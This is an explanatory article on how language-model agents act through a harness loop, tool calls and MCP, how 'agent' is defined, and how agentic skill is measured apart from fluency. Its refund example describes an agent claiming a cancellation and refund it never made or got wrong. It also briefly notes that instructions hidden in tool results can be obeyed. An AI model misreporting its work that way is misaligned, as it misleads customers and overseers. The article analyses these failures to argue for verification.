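# Agentic skills in language models and how they differ from fluent text

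## How does a program that produces text come to act?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Since the early 2020s, developers have connected these models to other software so that their output can query a database, change a file in a code repository or cancel an order in a shop. The resulting system is usually called an agent, though people dispute what the word should cover. The same mechanism produces both agentic skill and fluency. Agentic skill is the ability to achieve a required result by choosing actions in response to what the surroundings return. Fluency is the quality of being grammatical, coherent and confident, whether or not the text is true or matches anything the system has done.

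### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence $z_1, \dots, z_n$, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) writes this as $p_M(z_{n+1} \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)$, where $M$ is the model. A small program picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The model learns these probabilities in training. According to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025), developers typically pretrain the model on a large body of unlabelled text, fine-tune it on prompts paired with answers, and then adjust it towards answers that users find acceptable. Generating text changes nothing outside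 the computation, so a model can produce the words "I have cancelled your order" while the order in the shop's database remains unchanged.

### The loop around the model

A language model acts through a harness, the ordinary software around it that supplies instructions and tools, executes the model's calls, manages the text it receives, and determines when a run ends. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of coding agents, describes the model as a network that "never acts on its own" and the harness as the non-learned code that runs the loop. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sums this up in the equation agentic LLM = LLM + harness.

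A run starts when the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive as input. The context holds general instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model then generates tokens as it always does. Some of those tokens may form a tool call, a piece of structured output that names a function and its arguments, for example:

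```
{"name": "cancel_item", "arguments": {"order_id": "4417", "item_id": "A"}}
```

This is still only text. The harness recognises the format, runs the function with those arguments, and adds whatever the function returns to the end of the context. Then it runs the model again on the longer context. In pseudocode:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
repeat:
    reply = model(context)
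    add reply to context
    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = execute(call)      # the only line with outside effects
        add result to context
```

The model accounts for one line of this. All the outside effects happen in another line, which belongs to the harness.

A few more terms come from the older study of agents in computer science. The environment is whatever the actions affect and the observations come from, such as a database, a code repository or a website. Its state is its condition at a given moment, for instance which orders are cancelled. An observation is what comes back to the model after an action, and the trajectory is the full record of one run: messages, tool calls and results, in order. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, give the standard notation. At step $t$ the agent has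 the context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action, and it takes its next action according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. With a language model in the loop, the policy is next-token prediction under another name. If the action consists of tokens $z_1, \dots, z_m$, and the software samples straight from the model's distribution, then

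$$\pi(a_t \mid c_t) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_M(z_j \mid c_t, z_1, \dots, z_{j-1}).$$

So the model needs no separate component to act, but it must give high probability to the right call at the right point in a trajectory. Trajectories look rather different from most internet prose.

That formula does not include the state itself. The model receives observations, so if a lookup returns an incomplete record, the model has only that record to work from. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of the field, therefore study a configured system $S = (M, H, E, U)$, made up of the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates the task. In their account, the harness determines at least the system prompt (the standing instructions), the available actions, the form in which the model receives observations, what happens when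 the context fills up, and the rule for stopping.

### One refund, done and not done

Suppose a shop has a support agent. A customer has bought a $40 desk lamp and a $65 kettle in order 4417, and writes to ask to cancel the lamp and get the $40 refunded.

One possible response is a polite paragraph that thanks the customer, apologises for the inconvenience and ends, "I've cancelled the desk lamp and refunded $40 to your card. Your kettle will ship as planned." The reply contains no tool call, so the harness sends it to the customer and stops. The database still lists two active items and no refund, so the customer still receives the lamp a few days later.

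The other response begins with tool calls, and the customer sees none of them.

| Step | Tool call | Result added to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_order(order_id="4417")` | Item A: desk lamp, $40, not shipped. Item B: kettle, $65, not shipped. |
| 2 | `get_policy(topic="cancellation")` | Customers may cancel single items before shipping. Refunds go to the original card. |
| 3 | `cancel_item(order_id="4417", item_id="A")` | Item A cancelled. Refund issued: $40. |

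After the third result, the model produces a message with no tool call: "I've cancelled the desk lamp and refunded $40 to your card. Your kettle will ship as planned." The two closing messages are identical, but the databases differ by one cancelled item and a $40 refund.

The steps depend on each other in a way that sentences in a polite paragraph do not. The customer wrote "desk lamp", but the cancellation function takes an item code that exists only in the shop's records, so without step 1 the model could only guess it. If step 2 had returned a rule against cancelling part of an order, step 3 would have been wrong however well the model formatted it. If step 3 had returned an error, say because the lamp had already left the warehouse, the closing message would have had to be different.

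A worse failure than the empty paragraph would occur if step 3 named item B and the model still closed with the sentence about the lamp. The call would be valid, the function would run, and the result would show that the kettle was cancelled and $65 was being refunded. Someone who read only the closing sentence could not tell this run from the successful one, but the trajectory and the database would both show the error. Zhu and Cai therefore argue that verification should compare the observed state with what the user asked for, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is no substitute.

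### From prompts to a common protocol

The loop took its present form over about two years. ReAct, a paper by researchers at Princeton and Google from October 2022, had a model alternate between "thoughts", passages of reasoning that change nothing outside the model, and actions, which return an observation. ReAct prompted its main model, PaLM-540B, with a few hand-written examples of this pattern, and the model continued it without being trained to do so. For factual questions, the actions were `search`, `lookup` and `finish`, and the model used them on Wikipedia. On ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of 134 test games, compared with 45% for the best prompt that used the same examples with the thoughts removed. On WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must buy a product that fits an instruction, adding thoughts raised the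 success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%, while expert humans reached 59.6%.

The question-answering results were more mixed. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, ReAct scored 27.4%, while step-by-step reasoning without lookup scored 29.4%. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of plain reasoning and none of ReAct's. But faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for plain reasoning. That category includes runs where the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

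ReAct's scores are more certain than the reasons for them. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the gains on ALFWorld came from the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the test task, not from mixing reasoning with action. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, disrupted performance. This is a problem for ReAct as a theory of how models plan. It matters less for the loop, which later systems kept without relying on hand-written examples.

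In Toolformer, published by Meta in February 2023, Schick and colleagues trained tool use into a model's weights. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, to insert tool calls into ordinary text. In a sentence about 400 out of 1,400 participants passing a test, the model writes a calculator call for 400 / 1400, followed by a marker for the result. The software then interrupts generation, runs the calculator and inserts 0.29, and the model continues with "29%". The model could use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. On three sets of fill-in-the-fact questions, it beat the best GPT-J baseline by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 points, and it also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. It called the question-answering tool in 98.1% of cases, so that tool deserves most of the credit for the facts.

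Toolformer could not have handled the refund. Its five tools could fetch or compute information but could not change anything. Toolformer also allowed at most one call per input, to keep the model from calling tools endlessly without producing an answer, so the result of one call could not lead to a second call.

Model vendors then turned the idea into a product feature. In June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to detect when a request needed a function and to reply with arguments in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Developers described each function in a standard form and no longer had to write example trajectories. Given "What's the weather like in Boston?", the model would output a call to `get_current_weather` with a location and a temperature unit. In a blog note headed *OpenAI*, Willison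 pointed out that the developer's own code still runs the function and passes back the result, and called this in effect an implementation of the ReAct pattern. OpenAI also warned that text returned by a tool can contain instructions, which a model may follow. This is possible because the loop puts a tool's result in the same context as the user's request. OpenAI recommended that developers ask users to confirm before an agent sends an email or buys something.

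Function calling standardised the model's side of the exchange, but each data source still needed its own connector. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (November 2024) proposed a shared protocol, MCP, to remove this need. The owner of a service runs a server that exposes its data and tools in a common format, and any application with an MCP client can connect to it. With MCP, connecting ten applications to twenty services takes thirty implementations, one for each application and service, instead of up to two hundred separate connectors.

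The Model Context Protocol (2026) project released its current specification in July 2026. A call under it looks much like the one in the refund example, with a method (`tools/call`), a tool name (`search`) and an argument ("otters"). The new version dropped sessions, so a server no longer has to keep track of earlier requests from the same client. A server that needs continuity returns an explicit handle, such as an identifier for a shopping basket, and the model passes it back as an argument in the next call. The maintainers found that this worked better than hiding the connection in the network layer, because the handle is in the model's context and the model can use it with other tools.

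Adoption has been fast. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), who maintain the protocol, count more than 700 million downloads of its development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. The protocol now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. It specifies how a call is sent but doesn't affect whether the call is a good idea.

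### How agents are built in late 2026

Today's products still run essentially the same loop as the nine lines of pseudocode above. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) divides a coding harness into a control loop, a tool interface and context management, and names Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenHands as examples. Software development was the first large use of this loop. David Soria Parra, who co-created MCP, said in a September 2026 talk that one reason was that compilers and automated tests check the model's work and feed corrections back into the loop (covered in Japanese by ITmedia, *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*). Few offices have equivalent checks for a budget or a contract.

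Most of the engineering since 2023 has gone into what surrounds the loop. Every call and result lengthens the context, and models accept a limited amount of text. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) therefore checks the size of the context after each tool result and, if it has passed a set limit, compacts it before calling the model again. The harness's tools are typical of the period. The model can read, write and search files, run commands in a shell, search the web and fetch pages, and start or stop sub-agents, which are other models that work on parts of the task. Another 14 tools, exposed through an MCP server, let it operate a desktop. Project owners can add standing instructions in files with names such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md.

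Models also increasingly write short programs that call several tools, instead of emitting one call at a time. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of these designs, describes a cycle of planning, execution and verification in which programs run inside a restricted area, and automatic checks or human reviewers determine whether changes are kept or rolled back. Many coding agents also have a plan mode, in which the model may inspect files but not alter them. These rules are part of the harness, which vendors revise much more often than they retrain models. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour can therefore change overnight while its model stays the same.

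Stopping has also become more complicated. SuperCoder, the coding agent studied in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), ends a run when the model's output contains no tool call, when the run has used up its allowed turns, or when 30 minutes have passed. Under the first condition, the model can end the run by writing a paragraph that sounds finished, whether or not the job is done. The other two can end a run at any point, such as after an agent has cancelled the lamp order but before it has told the customer.

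## What counts as an agentic skill?

Researchers were arguing about the word "agent" long before ChatGPT. The programmer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, quotes a 1994 paper in which Michael Wooldridge repeated a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who study agents, much as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses other AI researchers. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an overview for the French data protection authority, still finds no universally accepted definition and cites a February 2026 OECD report that lists about ten.

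Some definitions are too loose to be useful. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, likes the definition "AI systems that can do work for you independently", which also covers a spam filter. People also use "agent" for quite different things. Bent (2025), in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, compares two papers from one AI conference. In one, the "agents" are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, the agents learn to play hide and seek through reinforcement learning. Darous reports that several European regulators use "agentic AI" for a group of agents working together, so "agentic" doesn't always mean "like an agent".

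### Loop, control or degree

Willison's own definition is "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." This is the loop that handled the refund, and the goal gives it a stopping condition. Willison does not require a user to set the goal, since one model can already set goals for another. He does not require a separate memory either, because the earlier steps stay in the context.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance determines which model call or tool comes next, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and picks its tools. Anthropic calls both "agentic systems", so a workflow counts as agentic even though it isn't an agent.

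Other researchers treat agency as a matter of degree. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, point out that even a thermostat meets the traditional definition of an agent, because it perceives its surroundings and acts on them. They list factors that lead people to call a system more agentic: a complex environment, goals given without instructions for reaching them, little supervision, and a design in which the model uses tools, makes plans and directs the control flow. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that increase agency: underspecification (the system gets a goal but no method), directness of impact (its outputs take effect without human intervention), goal-directedness and long-term planning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and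 Governance*, rate systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (causal impact on the environment), goal complexity and generality.

Bent proposes a minimum standard for agentic systems and a scale for rating how agentic the systems that meet it are. To meet the standard, a system must change its environment, pursue a goal through several steps and keep track of state.

The differences show up when the definitions meet actual systems. Take a fixed script that runs every night, gets a model to label each support email "refund", "delivery" or "other", and moves the email to the matching folder. Then take a search assistant that receives a question about a museum's opening hours, issues one web search and answers from the result. Finally, take a coding agent that receives a bug report and then reads files, edits them and runs the tests until they pass. Applying the wording of each definition gives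 roughly this:

| | Fixed script | Single search call | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | No: the model requests no tools | Yes, if the harness would have allowed further calls | Yes |
| Anthropic | No: a workflow | Unclear: a model with one tool, the building block of workflows and agents alike | Yes |
| Bent | No: no goal pursued over several steps | No: the search changes nothing | Yes |
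| Kapoor and colleagues; Chan and colleagues | Low: unsupervised, but code fixes every step | Fairly low: the model picks the query, with no direct impact | High |

Everyone agrees that the coding agent counts, and few would say the script does. Anthropic describes something close to the script, a workflow that sorts customer queries into general questions, refund requests and technical support. Chan and colleagues similarly consider factory robots autonomous but without agency, because they run for long periods without an operator but only within set confines. People disagree mainly about the search call.

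Ratings by degree avoid that argument but produce odd results. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools, higher than the Go program AlphaGo on efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The efficacy rating is based on the chatbot's influence on its readers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is rated one level above ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality, where the two are equal. These ratings are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's judgements of old products rather than measurements. Under Bent's criteria, a basic chatbot isn't an agent.

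Anthropic's question about control is the most useful one for studying agentic skill, because a run is evidence of that skill only for the steps the model chose. Suppose the shop from the refund example used a workflow in which fixed code looks up the order, asks the model which item the customer means, and cancels that item. The database would end up the same as after a successful agent run, but the programmer would have chosen the tools, their order and the stopping point. The run would show only that the model can match "desk lamp" to an item code.

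"More agentic" is no clearer than "agent". Zhu and Cai observed in 2026 that people use the phrase for at least four changes: a stronger base model, a richer harness, a longer-running task, or access to a more consequential environment. Any of these can happen without the others. The shop's agent would become "more agentic" if the owner swapped in a better model, added a tool for courier records, put it in charge of a return that takes two weeks, or moved it from a test copy of the database to the live one. Only the new model brings any new ability of its own. Moving to the live database doesn't improve the agent, but it does mean that mistakes cost real money.

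### Eight parts and a test for each

Calling a whole system agentic doesn't specify what to measure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks test specific capabilities, such as solving competitive programming problems, rather than the components that make a system agentic, and that there is no standard set of methods for testing those components. There is no agreed list of components either, but the available accounts overlap a good deal. Zhu and Cai say that a model in a loop must choose the right subgoal, fit arguments to the required format, recognise when a result is incomplete or adversarial, preserve relevant state and stop for the right reason. Anthropic's description includes going back to the user for information and recovering from errors. Recognising when to do nothing brings the total to eight components, and each can be tested in the refund shop.

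| Part | Observable test |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | The shop has `cancel_item` and `return_item`. For an unshipped lamp, the model calls `cancel_item`. |
| Filling in arguments | The call names order 4417 and item A. |
| Reading results | The lookup shows that the lamp has already shipped, and the model does not try to cancel it. |
| Tracking state | Twenty messages after the cancellation, the customer asks what is still coming. The model names only the kettle and does not cancel the lamp again. |
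| Asking for missing facts | The customer has a lamp in each of two open orders. The model asks which one before cancelling anything. |
| Refraining | Shop policy forbids cancelling part of an order. The database is the same at the end as at the start. |
| Recovering from errors | `cancel_item` times out. The model checks whether the cancellation went through before trying again. |
| Stopping | The run ends once the refund exists, and not earlier. |

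A tester can read most of these results from the trajectory or the database, without judging how well the model writes. But a model can easily pass some of the tests for the wrong reason. A model that asks a question before every action will pass the test with two lamps, and a model that never cancels anything will pass the test for refraining. Each of these tests therefore needs a matching test in which acting is correct, such as one with a customer who has only one lamp.

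The parts also depend on one another. If the model sends the wrong item code, it may have copied the code carelessly, or it may have looked up the wrong order three steps earlier. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, has a method for separating such causes. For a task $T$ that depends on earlier tasks, the experimenters put the earlier tasks into a chosen condition $a$ and measure

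$$C_a = \Pr(\text{success on } T \mid do(\text{earlier tasks} = a)).$$

The $do$ means they impose the condition instead of waiting for it to occur. They measure success with nothing supplied ("natural capability"), with correct answers to the earlier tasks supplied ("intrinsic capability"), and with false answers supplied ("resilience capability").

If the shop's model picks the right item in 60% of runs when it does its own lookup, and in 97% when the tester puts the correct order record into the context, most of the failures come from the lookup. The tester can also put in a false record to see whether the model notices that something is wrong, for instance when the record lists a toaster and a kettle but the customer wrote about a lamp.

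Sometimes a failure disappears even though the model has not improved. While building a coding agent, Anthropic found that the model made mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved out of the project's root directory. A relative path depends on the current location, so these were failures to track state. Anthropic changed the tool to require absolute paths, and the model then used it flawlessly because it no longer had to track its location.

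Another test covers several parts at once. Kenton and colleagues (2023), cited by Plaat and colleagues, propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In the shop, a tester could alter the software so that `cancel_item` only pauses an item and `void_item` cancels it, and update the tool descriptions to match. A model that reads the descriptions and switches to `void_item` is choosing the tool by its effect. If the model keeps calling `cancel_item`, it is probably repeating a familiar pattern, which makes its earlier successes weaker evidence of agentic skill.

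### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers have long debated how the ability to do something relates to knowledge of facts about it. In the 1940s Gilbert Ryle separated knowing how from knowing that, and attacked the view, now called intellectualism, that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes his best-known argument, a regress, and notes that scholars disagree about its exact form. Suppose nobody can do anything intelligently without first contemplating some fact about how to do it. Contemplating is also something people do well or badly, so contemplating intelligently would require contemplating another fact first, and so on without end. Since people do act intelligently, Ryle concluded that knowing how is not a kind of knowing that.

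Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001. The regress needs two premises, first that doing something employs knowledge of how to do it, and second that employing knowledge of a fact requires contemplating that fact. Lecture notes headed *stanley and williamson* explain why the two are hard to hold together. The first premise is plausible only for intentional actions. If contemplating a fact need not be intentional, the first premise does not apply to it and the regress never starts. If contemplating must be intentional, the second premise looks false, because people use what they know all the time without deliberately contemplating it. Stanley and Williamson hold that someone who knows how to swim knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim, and thinks of it in a practical manner. Critics find the idea of thinking of it "in a practical manner" obscure. *Knowing how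 to* (Navarro, 2021) describes the proposal as highly contested, with rival theories following on both sides.

Measuring language models does not require settling this debate. Neither side has to accept that reciting the steps of a refund is enough to be able to carry one out. Researchers can test whether a model that identifies the right action also takes it, and they call the difference between how often it identifies the right action and how often it takes it the knowing-doing gap.

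Ryle's regress has a loose counterpart in models that write a plan (a "thought" in ReAct) before each tool call. A model can also write a plan well or badly, and it writes the first plan without an earlier one to guide it. So at some point the model has to produce a good next step without first writing down why.

### What it takes to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrow from philosophical work on human abilities. Put crudely, they say a model has a capability to do something when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they take no position on how far models are agents.

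To say that a model has a skill is to make a general claim, like "Jian can hit a home run", which a miss on the next pitch doesn't refute. Testing such a claim requires a set of occasions on which the model could use the skill, and a rule for what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who says he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If his examiners use only Yuan vases, the results bear on his claim only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are similar. Similarly, a model's success at cancelling items in a tidy test database is evidence of how it would do in a real shop only if the shop's records look much the same.

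A tester also has to decide what "the model" is. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that assigns scores to possible next tokens. On this definition, the background conditions include the sampling procedure, the harness, and any "skill" in the vendors' sense of a stored procedure that an agent loads when needed. The claim "this model can process refunds" is therefore incomplete without a statement of those conditions. Harding and Sharadin add that when the surrounding software becomes complex enough, it makes sense to treat the combination as a new model, which is close to Zhu and Cai's configured system.

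This is why a single failure doesn't refute a capability. The model may not have attempted the task, for example because its standing instructions tell it to pass all refunds to a human. The conditions may have been bad, as with the relative file paths, or the sampling may have picked an unlikely token. A single success can also come from luck, or from a harness that did the difficult part.

A single run places only weak limits on a model's success rate. Let $p$ be the probability that a run succeeds. At the usual 95% standard, one failure rules out only values of $p$ above 0.95, and one success rules out only values below 0.05. If all of $n$ independent runs fail, the upper limit on $p$ solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which for large $n$ gives about $3/n$. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies this to reasoning problems. No success in 128 attempts puts the limit at about 2.3%, and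 the paper treats problems with a success rate below that level as effectively impossible for the model. Zhu and Cai point out that one completed run can show that a task is feasible but gives little information about rare failures.

Researchers also disagree about how large $p$ must be before they speak of a capability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy, the chance of a correct answer on one attempt, from capability, which requires only that a correct answer lie within the range of what the model can produce. The threshold there is typically between 0.1% and 1%. The chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

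$$p_k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

so a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. By this paper's standard, the problem is within the model's capability. By the standard of *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, success at it is practically impossible, and under Harding and Sharadin's account 2% is nowhere near "reliably".

A low threshold makes sense when a checker can pick the one good answer out of 128. It makes much less sense for refunds, because each attempt can change the database and the customer won't wait through repeated attempts. Agentic skill therefore needs a standard closer to Harding and Sharadin's, and measures such as pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed, quantify it.

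### Do these systems act?

Some people object to describing language models as agentic. They say a model only produces text, and that the acting is done by the harness or by the people who built and deployed it. Willison uses the word "agent" but denies that these systems have agency in the human sense. He writes that people form their own goals and intentions and can take responsibility for what they do, while AI agents "can do nothing of the sort". Chan and colleagues discuss critics who call AI agency a myth that hides the decisions and labour of the humans behind the system.

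Chan and colleagues share the worry about responsibility but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who decide in advance that software cannot have agency will fail to notice when they are handing control to it. In their view, saying that a system has a degree of agency does not shift moral responsibility onto it, just as an employer can be liable for harm that an employee causes.

The fact that software executes the text does not by itself settle whether the model acts. A manager who emails "cancel item A" also produces only text, which somebody else carries out, yet most people would say the manager cancelled the item. The manager differs from the model in having intentions and being accountable, but philosophers disagree about whether action requires intention. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe three views. On the intentional view, an agent acts because of mental states such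 as beliefs and desires, as when someone deliberately reaches for a cup of coffee. On the non-intentional view, someone who catches a falling object by reflex is also acting. The hierarchical view separates creatures that simply follow their desires from those that can also reflect on them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own framework does not require humanlike mental states, since a robot can find its way around a room without humanlike beliefs about it. Bent avoids the dispute by using the term "agenticness" and leaving "agency" to philosophers.

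If acting requires beliefs and desires, tests of tool use won't show whether a model acts, because a correct trajectory can look the same with or without them. But most claims about agentic skill don't depend on whether the model acts in this sense. A tester can still check whether the lamp is still on the order, whether the next call changes when the lookup returns something different, and how often a particular model and harness succeed at a set of tasks. The difference between causing harm directly and causing it through people doesn't depend on it either. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their output, whereas agentic systems can cause it directly, for example by hacking a website.

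Claims about motives are harder to support. Anyone with access can verify that a refund reported in the closing message is not in the database. Saying that the agent lied about the refund also attributes an intention to deceive, which the message and the database are not enough to establish.

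## Why does fluent language say little about the ability to act?

People who can explain a job well can often do it, so a clear and polite message from a support agent looks like a sign of competence. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) calls this inference the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. The inference is fairly reliable for people, who usually speak and act from the same knowledge and goals, but unreliable for machines. People credited even Eliza, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, with intelligence.

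### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues divide linguistic competence into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is getting the language right, such as knowing that "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" needs "are" even though the nearest noun, "bedroom", is singular. Functional competence is using language to achieve things in the world, which requires abilities that aren't specific to language. They discuss four: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, social reasoning, and situation modelling (keeping track of people and objects as a story or conversation goes on).

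These terms only partly match fluency and agentic skill. Fluency includes a confident tone, which formal competence doesn't require. Situation modelling is close to tracking state, but a model can show it by answering a question, without acting. Most of the research on the distinction is therefore indirect evidence about agents.

The distinction comes from neuroscience. In brain scans, a network in the frontal and temporal lobes responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow logical arguments or read computer code. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language, yet some can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. People with semantic dementia show roughly the opposite pattern, in that they can still speak but lose knowledge of the world, such as the fact that pumpkins are usually orange.

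In 2024, Mahowald and colleagues judged that language models were close to human level in formal competence in English but patchy in functional competence. That assessment is now out of date. Their examples included GPT-3 failing at three-digit addition and GPT-4 failing at arithmetic with large numbers. They did not rule out functional competence, but expected it to need specialised training or external modules such as calculators, and today's agents have both.

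Fluent language is weak evidence that a model can act, and the order in which models learn things probably shows this better than any list of past failures. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) tracked a model during training and found that it began to write well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens, with no matching jump in its scores on maths, world knowledge and common sense. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), the open model OLMo 2 passed 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on false-belief tasks, which ask what a character wrongly believes. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) reports that models trained on a human-scale amount of text learned the form of the "let alone" construction, as in "he can't walk, let alone run", but not its meaning.

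### Are the two separate inside a model?

Mahowald and colleagues suggested that models might need separate mechanisms for formal and functional competence, as the brain seems to have. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) tested whether five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters had already developed this separation. The study used five formal tasks, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and five functional ones, such as recalling which object is in Box F after reading about several boxes.

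For each task they looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to do the task. They estimated how much each connection mattered, kept the most important ones, and fed the rest of the network signals from an altered input, such as "The key on the cabinet". If the model still behaves as it did on the original input, the circuit contains what the task needs. Their measure of this, faithfulness, is

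$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset},$$

where $m$ is the whole model's performance, $m_C$ is the circuit's, and $m_\emptyset$ is performance when every signal comes from the altered input. They took the smallest circuit with $F$ of at least 0.85. The agreement circuit used 0.71% of the model's connections on average.

They then compared circuits on two measures. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Cross-task faithfulness is how well one task's circuit performs another task.

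| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The circuits for the formal tasks lack the high overlap expected of a brain-like language network. But a circuit for one task works somewhat better on other tasks in the same group than on tasks in the other group, and a clustering analysis of cross-task faithfulness put all the formal tasks together, apart from the functional ones. The evidence for separation is therefore mixed, and Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that it comes from ten tasks, small models and one faithfulness threshold.

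Whether a model uses the same machinery for grammar and for tracking boxes matters little for agents, because shared machinery could still be good enough for grammar and too weak for tracking boxes.

### Objections to the distinction

van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, find the distinction useful but doubt that tests on models can isolate the functional half. A person with aphasia can compose music without using any words. A language model receives the reasoning test as text, so its answer may depend on verbal patterns that have little to do with reasoning. They also object to treating thought as something a system either has or lacks, since people who excel at logic may be hopeless at reading other people's intentions. Agentic tests avoid part of the first problem. The instructions are still text, but the tester checks a database, and a well-worded reply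 doesn't change the database.

Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, dispute the claim about formal competence. In their examples, ChatGPT detects agreement errors inconsistently and rejects an acceptable sentence about a child eating breakfast with dirty socks. These are a few exchanges with a 2023 chatbot, so they are weak evidence about current models. Their objection to the brain evidence is stronger. Even if brain damage can separate two abilities in an adult, those abilities may not have developed separately. Hanna and colleagues also cite neuroscientists who question the reliance on brain scans, or the idea of separating formal from functional language.

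If the critics are right about the brain, the analogy with people weakens. But a more direct argument about language models does not depend on neuroscience.

### A probable sentence and an unchanged database

Call the model's reply $y$, its context $c$ and the state of the shop's database $s$. If two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ leave exactly the same text in the context, then

$$p_M(y \mid c, s_1) = p_M(y \mid c, s_2) = p_M(y \mid c).$$

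This isn't an experimental result. It follows from the fact that the context is the model's only input.

In the refund example, the model's context contains nothing from the database before the first tool call. At that point, "I've cancelled the desk lamp and refunded $40 to your card" is still a natural continuation, because customer-service replies often look like that. Its probability is the same whether the lamp is still on the order, a colleague cancelled it an hour ago, or order 4417 doesn't exist.

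Mahowald and colleagues point out that pretraining rewards plausible continuations whether or not they are true. For well-known facts, the plausible continuation is usually also the true one, because people write "Paris" after "the capital of France is" far more often than any other city. The five models that Hanna and colleagues studied named capitals correctly 93% to 97% of the time. But the training text does not contain the current status of a customer's order, and a model can learn what refund messages look like without having any information about that customer's refund.

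A tool call can supply that information. Once the harness adds "Item A cancelled. Refund issued: $40" to the context, the probability of the closing message can depend on what happened. Whether it does depend on it is a matter of training. A tester could keep the rest of the context fixed, replace the result with "Error: item already shipped", and compute

$$\Delta = \log p_M(y \mid c_{\text{success}}) - \log p_M(y \mid c_{\text{error}}).$$

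If $\Delta$ is close to zero, the model is about as likely to announce the refund after an error as after a success. A large positive value means the tool's result affects what the model writes.

The same problem applies to tool calls. The call that cancels the kettle differs from the correct one by a single character. Pretraining minimises the average of $-\log p_M$ over all tokens, so the token that decides which item gets cancelled has no more weight than a comma. Later training can reward the outcome instead.

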